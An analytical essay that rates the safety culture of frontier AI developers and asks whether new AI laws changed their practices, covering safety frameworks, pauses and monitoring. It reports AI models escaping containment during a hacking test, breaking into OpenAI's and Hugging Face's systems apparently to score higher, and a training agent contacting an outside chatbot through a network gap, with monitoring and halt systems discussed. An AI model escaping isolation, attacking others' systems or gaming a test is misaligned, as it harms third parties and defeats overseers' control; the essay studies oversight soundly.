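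These scores are low even by the standards of the calculative stage. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion because its framework described a similar position in detail. Hudson thought that calculative structures were easy to copy, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is where developers can borrow most from other industries, but in 2025 most developers hadn't done so. Several have revised their frameworks since then, as laws took effect.

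Most frameworks also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, concentrating instead on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a weakness in the area where Hudson expected proactive companies to differ from calculative ones.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A framework that describes a risk officer earns points whether or not the officer has ever stopped anything. A company may also have careful testers but a vague framework because its lawyers wanted it vague. The index draws on more than frameworks, but its panel also had to judge companies from outside. It doesn't cover the year's most instructive episode, which came a month after its evidence ended.

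### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the breach as an attempt by the models to score higher on the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

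OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of evaluations with tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power those models used.

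Hudson describes the reactive stage as doing a lot after an accident. But a purely reactive company would probably have repaired the service the models escaped through and gone back to work. OpenAI changed its rules for frontier research in general, at considerable cost. OpenAI said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had not harmed anybody, so acting on that evidence was more than reactive.

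OpenAI's monitoring before July looks calculative. The company had concentrated on models its staff used and on frontier training runs, because it considered these the riskiest, and had not covered every run that used tools. The breach came from an evaluation, an activity meant to make the models safer. A proactive company might have asked earlier what could go wrong in the evaluation itself.

The next escape was a better test of what OpenAI had learned. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. Detection had improved a great deal since July, when OpenAI began its security response only the day after an internal service had become unstable and stopped.

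Stopping the agent still took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert fell under that rule, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. A good rule that nobody has tested under realistic conditions is a familiar problem at the calculative stage, as the button test on the gas sensor also showed.

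OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now has a central halt system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is a large improvement if the switch caused the delay in September, but it can't make people decide faster. If, for example, staff spent 100 of the 150 minutes working out what was happening and 50 on a switch that didn't work, a perfect switch would still have left the agent running for 100 minutes. The company would also have to practise making the decision, ideally at night and with a confusing alert.

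The September pause is stronger evidence of a proactive attitude than the August one, because nobody seems to have been harmed and a reactive company would have carried on. OpenAI's policy is now to investigate failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause damage. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree about publishing it. The company also has its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolation. These are proactive practices on paper, and an assessor could check them by asking how many incidents employees have nominated and what happened to those nominations.

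Safety cases are at an earlier stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This candour makes OpenAI's safety cases less likely to go unused, as the early ones in the chemical industry did. They will still be calculative at best until there is evidence that a safety case changed or prevented a training run.

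### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's clearest act of caution was not prompted by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

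On its face, this is what a proactive company does. Managers decided that their safeguards were not good enough and held up production until they could improve them. Amodei uses the word "proactively" and denies that any incident at Anthropic, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. OpenAI's troubles may still have influenced it, but learning from another company's accident is to Anthropic's credit.

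One reason for caution about the label is that Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing legislation, where he presents the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in its proposals. Like much of the safety work that Rae and Provan describe, the delay also serves to persuade outsiders, though it may still be sincere. The staff's actions during the six weeks matter more than the announcement. The delay is a real safety measure only if they have set conditions for starting training in January and will wait longer if the tests show that those conditions haven't been met.

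Anthropic's written promises also did not require the delay. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Anthropic slowed down after loosening its pledge. Outsiders can't rely on such a decision, even if it could suggest that the company no longer needs the rule, because it depends on who is in charge. Hudson warned that companies often slip back when the leader behind a new culture leaves.

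Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raises a different objection, that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for the technology it is building (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If he is right, Anthropic could be fully proactive and still very dangerous. The ladder describes how people deal with hazards, so a crew with excellent habits could rate highly even at a plant that nobody should have built. In oil and gas, assessors could usually assume that a careful company was able to control its process.

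### What employees say

Hearts and Minds workshops begin with the staff, and the EU code suggests anonymous surveys. Without survey results for each team, an assessor has to rely on petitions and on what employees tell journalists.

Over the summer, staff at frontier developers circulated a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People at a pathological company would not sign such a letter, but the petition is weak evidence that employees feel free to challenge their own managers, because signing takes less courage when the chief executive has signed too.

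*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, gives a less comfortable picture. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described models that were far stronger than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

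In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even if that harms its own interests.

Employees' worry about the models is not a bad sign in itself, because chronic unease belongs at the top of Hudson's ladder. A company where nobody doubted the safety of a model this powerful would be more alarming. The distrust of executives is harder to dismiss, because Hudson's grid treats workers' doubt that managers mean what they say as a sign of the calculative stage, and Mills reports something close to that.

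It is unclear how much weight to give the report. Two dozen people are a small share of two large companies, some may not be employees, and those who worry most have the most reason to talk to a journalist. They may have raised their concerns internally first and been taken seriously, or they may never have tried. An assessor would want to know which, because if they never tried, the company has a problem with internal reporting as well as with its models.

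Embedded evaluators may soon provide better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot in November 2026 with four organisations, including METR, and its protocols cover discussions with employees. The assessors mainly examine models and safeguards, but someone who spends weeks inside a company could also find out whether the people who answer alerts feel able to stop an important run, which no rating of documents can establish.

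### A warning a week before launch

An invented case shows how the stages might differ at an AI developer. A company plans to release a model next Tuesday. A tester gives it 50 attempts to break into a simulated water plant, and it succeeds three times. The previous model never succeeded. The company's written limit, if it has one, is five successes out of 50.

At a reactive developer, the head of product asks whether customers have ever used one of the company's models to attack a water plant. They haven't, so the launch goes ahead, and the tester gets a promise that someone will look into the risk next quarter. If there had been an attack a month earlier, the head of product would have cancelled the launch within an hour.

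At a calculative developer, the tester enters the result of three successes in 50 attempts in the risk register, and a committee compares it with the limit of five. The model launches, with the result in its published report. An auditor would find that the company had followed its framework exactly. The procedure has value, because the committee would have held the model back after six successes, whatever the head of product wanted. But nobody asks how far to trust the result. A model with a true success rate of one in ten, which is exactly the company's limit, would still have three or fewer successes in about a quarter of such tests.

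At a proactive developer, the head of product asks the tester what bothers her about the result. She explains that the model was tested without the software tools that customers will have. They repeat the test with the tools, and the model succeeds 11 times. The company postpones the launch by three weeks to add safeguards, and the head of product has to explain the delay to some angry customers. The testers also change the test and recheck two older models that had passed the flawed version.

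The hardest part to predict is who wins if the tester and the head of product disagree. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Leaders normally have the last word at every stage of the ladder, so an assessor would learn more from how often they have overruled their own experts and what happened to those experts afterwards.

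OpenAI's handling of Astra is the nearest real case. On 7 August, the company determined that the model might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools while it ran more tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards for release. Treating a model as dangerous until the evidence is in resembles the proactive developer's response. But this happened a month after the Hugging Face breach, when everyone at the company was already thinking about hacking by models. The same caution about a different danger, after a year without incidents, would be stronger evidence of a proactive culture.

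### A profile of the two leading developers

For Anthropic and OpenAI, there is enough evidence for a rough placement on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Likely stage | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written system for managing severe risks | Calculative | Both have frameworks, limits and test reports, with gaps in oversight | Fairly high |
| Response to incidents | OpenAI: reactive in July, between calculative and proactive by autumn. Anthropic: unclear | The pauses, wider monitoring and the slow stop in September | Moderate for OpenAI |
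| Search for new hazards | Between calculative and proactive | OpenAI's constant tests of its own isolation; Anthropic's delay; frameworks that neglected unknown risks | Low, because the companies describe their own conduct |
| Power to stop work | OpenAI: calculative. Anthropic: unclear | OpenAI's halt system and alert rules; leaders who can overrule the safety group | Low without a record of their decisions |
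| Safety against speed | Mixed | Both slowed down at a cost, and both weakened pledges to pause | Low |
| Trust between staff and executives | Calculative, perhaps lower | Employees' fears about profits and executives | Very low |

The other seven companies are harder to place. Google DeepMind has most of the paperwork of the calculative stage. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its danger limits to release decisions. On documents alone, these four are below the calculative stage. But a company can test its models carefully without publishing a framework. The index also attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, so an outsider's rating may reflect a country's rules as well as a company's habits.

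The last row of the table could change the others. If Mills's sources are typical of their colleagues, some of the practices that look proactive from outside may depend on a few leaders whom the staff do not trust, and would probably lapse under commercial pressure. But if they are an unusually worried minority, the two companies may be further up the ladder than their frameworks suggest. A well-run anonymous survey of the people who test models and answer alerts, with results for each team, could settle much of this in a few weeks.

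## Have the laws changed how AI developers work?

The public evidence consists mostly of the safety frameworks that developers had before the laws and those they have published since. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before any of the laws, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels built on existing frameworks, so the leading developers had already done much of what the new laws required.

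### Fuller frameworks with gaps

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The institute complains that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

| Developer | What the index credits | What it still wants |
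|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A comparatively detailed framework, with commitments to outside audits | Numerical thresholds tied to levels of risk |
| OpenAI | Broad risk assessment and strong outside testing | Measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce; no power for leaders to overrule the safety group |
| Google DeepMind | New coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company | Measurable thresholds, an executive risk officer and an independent audit |
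| Meta | More detail on which risks it looks for and how harm might come about | Measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework |
| xAI | A fuller framework | Tests of whether models can do AI research; a link between danger limits and release decisions |

If a limit such as "significant help to an attacker" has no number, someone has to interpret it after seeing the result, perhaps a week before the launch. A framework can comply with California's law without numbers or an independent audit.

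### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic made the most debated change. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after California's law did. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had committed the company not to train or deploy any model that could do catastrophic damage unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

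Williams and Freund describe several other changes:

- Security: protecting model weights from thieves backed by a state is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing, weaker level of protection.
- Automated research: the old policy set a threshold at a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Past that point, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year, and Anthropic no longer promises to write the case.
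- Kinds of risk: the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It also drops cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold.

The timing of the second change looks bad. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of updates that on 10 February it judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the old research threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to be confident of this. It removed the threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by such models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6, also on 10 February.

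The old promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote added in the second version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

### What Anthropic added

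The new policy requires Anthropic to produce two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, non-binding goals for safety work, and Anthropic grades itself against them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and where the company's practice has departed from what the last report described.

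By April, Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These were easy goals to start with, because a company can meet both without becoming any safer. Anthropic did then replace the first with more detailed goals. A harder goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would be a proactive practice if someone follows up on what the search finds.

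Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff, who can tell whether a safeguard works as described. Outsiders have less information, and the policy requires an external review only if a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the risk. In April, Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. A separate yearly external review checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether they worked, which is the usual weakness of audits at the calculative stage.

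The policy still mentions delays, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it is clearly ahead of everyone else or all its close competitors can make such an argument for their own models. Neither condition is met if one careless competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it did in November.

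Later versions made some thresholds more exact. The research threshold in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to AI abilities improving at double the normal rate. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined growth is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two years' growth in one year would then be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This threshold is much easier to check than a vague phrase like "dramatic acceleration", but it is also very high.

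### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The second reason was that Washington had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

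These reasons rest on an argument about competitors. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can also make this argument, and every developer may see itself that way.

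Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it, just as managers whose bonuses depend on injury rates have a reason not to report injuries. Without those consequences for declaring it, Anthropic's staff may find it easier to write that a model is dangerous.

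Companies may also find it easier to release the model anyway, which is Williams and Freund's main worry. A company that released a model after promising to pause would face an outcry. It would probably attract less attention if it said in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high and then justified the release. Williams and Freund also fear that companies which copied the old policy will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They argue that Anthropic could have made some firm promises without much burden, such as minimum spending on its roadmap goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

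Their first reaction was negative, but they became more favourable after studying the policy. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they thought admitting a constraint was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, describing the weakened pledges at Anthropic and three other developers as a "moving goalpost". The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

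None of Anthropic's stated reasons is a fear of being sued. If anything, the company blames governments for regulating too little.

### One document for the law and another for the company

The rewrite also did not change the document that California enforces, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the state's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use the framework to meet legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice.

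In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, it openly dropped a commitment from the policy it had kept outside the law's scope.

The legal document is broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which Anthropic dropped from the policy. Omitting cyberattacks soon looked odd, since Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would surely have tested Mythos for hacking even without the law, but the law required it to keep a written process for a danger that its own policy no longer listed. This is some evidence that a legal minimum is useful even for a leading developer.

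OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the document serves as its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

The law led OpenAI to address manipulation again but has not, so far, produced a test for it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's 2026 document again includes it, as one of four kinds of risk. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three kinds, but none for manipulation. It calls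 its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be right, since influence campaigns are easier to see in use than in a laboratory.

Parts of the document are more substantial. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Other parts commit the company to little. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it applies "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which ones each tier requires. The legal department oversees updates to the document, although safety staff can propose them.

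The section on security states that OpenAI runs its models in isolation, with limited outside connections by default. Less than two months later, models got out of their isolation and into Hugging Face's systems. The statement may have been true, since the isolation existed but failed. A regulator who checked only whether OpenAI followed its framework might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's voluntary framework changed for different reasons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite it in August, after the breach and when the Astra model was close to the "Critical" level for hacking. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety documentation. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according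 to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed the worst risks within weeks of publishing a fuller account of its assessment methods.

Keeping two documents partly solves Hudson's problem of how to hold companies to a minimum without punishing those that aim higher, because a developer can set stricter goals in the voluntary document without risking a fine for missing them. The drawback is that the state enforces the less ambitious document, and the company can weaken the voluntary one whenever it likes. Much depends on which document staff use when they decide on a release. For Astra, OpenAI applied the threshold in the voluntary document.

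### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

A developer deciding whether to promise outside tests of every major model has to weigh the goodwill it would gain against the expected cost of breaking the promise. Suppose the goodwill is worth $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that the company will skip a test and lose $10 million from the bad press. The expected cost is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million, so the promise is worth making. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would raise the expected cost only to 0.1 × $11 million = $1.1 million. But if a public lawsuit also cost the company $15 million in legal fees and lost contracts, the expected cost would be 0.1 × $26 million = $2.6 million, and the company would do better to promise nothing, or to promise only "appropriate" testing.

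On these invented figures, the risk of a lawsuit discourages the developer from making the promise, and the fine hardly matters. Vague wording is attractive because it makes a breach harder to prove.

The reply is that enforcement makes the remaining promises more reliable. Suppose ten developers voluntarily promise outside tests and five carry them out. After a law makes such promises binding, four developers withdraw theirs and the other six run the tests. There are four fewer promises, but one more developer has its models tested, and customers can tell which developers do. Counting the promises in frameworks before and after a law therefore can't show whether the law made anyone safer.

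Direct evidence for either view is scarce. OpenAI's legal document is worded modestly, as one would expect if lawyers wanted promises that are easy to keep. But companies were loosening their promises before California passed its law. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list of tracked risks, and a month later Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders.

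Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. That suggests a firm promise can change what a company does, but this promise had no legal force, so the example doesn't show that a law would add anything.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over California's law was about this kind of wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) describes both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

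OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent models with this rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI answered that they were needed only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

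This answer is weakest in its evidence about the model's ability to work alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

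OpenAI maintains that it complied, and the allegation has not been proven. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the state may be investigating without saying so. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from an unclear sentence in its own framework. It also gives some support to the view that the laws have changed how developers work, because the law gave the watchdog a reason to read the framework closely, and OpenAI had to explain in public how it had reached its decision.

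The same complaint would be harder to make about the document OpenAI published in May, because it contains no rule requiring safeguards against deception or sabotage once a model reaches a particular level of hacking ability. OpenAI doesn't cite the dispute as a reason for writing it this way, and the voluntary framework still exists. But if the state can enforce only the newer document, OpenAI is legally accountable for less.

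It is similarly unclear whether California could require an incident report on the Hugging Face breach. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the only provision that could apply is the one on models that deceive their developer, which excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The models got round OpenAI's controls during a hacking test. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the test was designed to make them do that, and about whether they deceived anyone. It would be a poor result if the state's reporting rules did not cover such an instructive near miss.

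### Leaders and laggards

If the laws improve safety at AI companies, the weakest companies should improve most. Meta fits this prediction, having risen from sixth to fourth place in the index with a more detailed framework. If the laws instead create a trap, weak companies should produce the documents and change little else. xAI fits that prediction. It published a fuller framework but fell from fourth place to seventh, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

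Mistral came last although it is based in the EU and signed the code. The institute wants it to publish a full framework, which the code does not require. Evidence collection for the index also ended in June, before the AI Office was due to receive its enforcement powers. Mistral's poor result is therefore weak evidence about European law.

The evidence on the leaders is mixed too. A trap should make them drop practices that the law does not require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all weakened their pledges to pause, but Anthropic and OpenAI later paused or delayed work anyway. Anthropic also goes beyond the law by publishing its Risk Reports, since California requires only confidential summaries of the risks from internal models. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents overlap with what the laws require, so already having to collect the information may have made the public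 reports easier to produce.

The frameworks have grown more alike in at least one way, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added manipulation to the risks they cover. This similarity is less worrying than it would be among oil companies with different plants, because the two companies sell similar models with similar dangers.

### What else could explain the changes

Several things happened to these companies at once in 2026, and the law is a better explanation for some changes than for others:

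| Change | Case for the law | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | Strong: published 13 days before the law took effect | Few, though much of it describes older practices |
| Anthropic's new voluntary policy, February 2026 | Weak | Competition, inconclusive tests, little federal action |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Strong: OpenAI gives the laws as its purpose | Few |
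| Google DeepMind's new subjects | Moderate: the EU code covers them | Competitors' frameworks, more capable models |
| OpenAI's rewrite of its voluntary framework, from August 2026 | Weak | The Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and pauses | Weak | The same breach and a later escape |

The only changes with strong evidence of legal influence are in documents. The largest known changes in daily work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, followed an accident or a jump in what models could do. The law may still have influenced these changes, for instance by making executives more nervous about a second breach, but there is no public evidence that it did.

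The record is also very short. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Over the same period, models became far more capable, so a company could have improved its practices considerably and still be running greater risks than a year ago.
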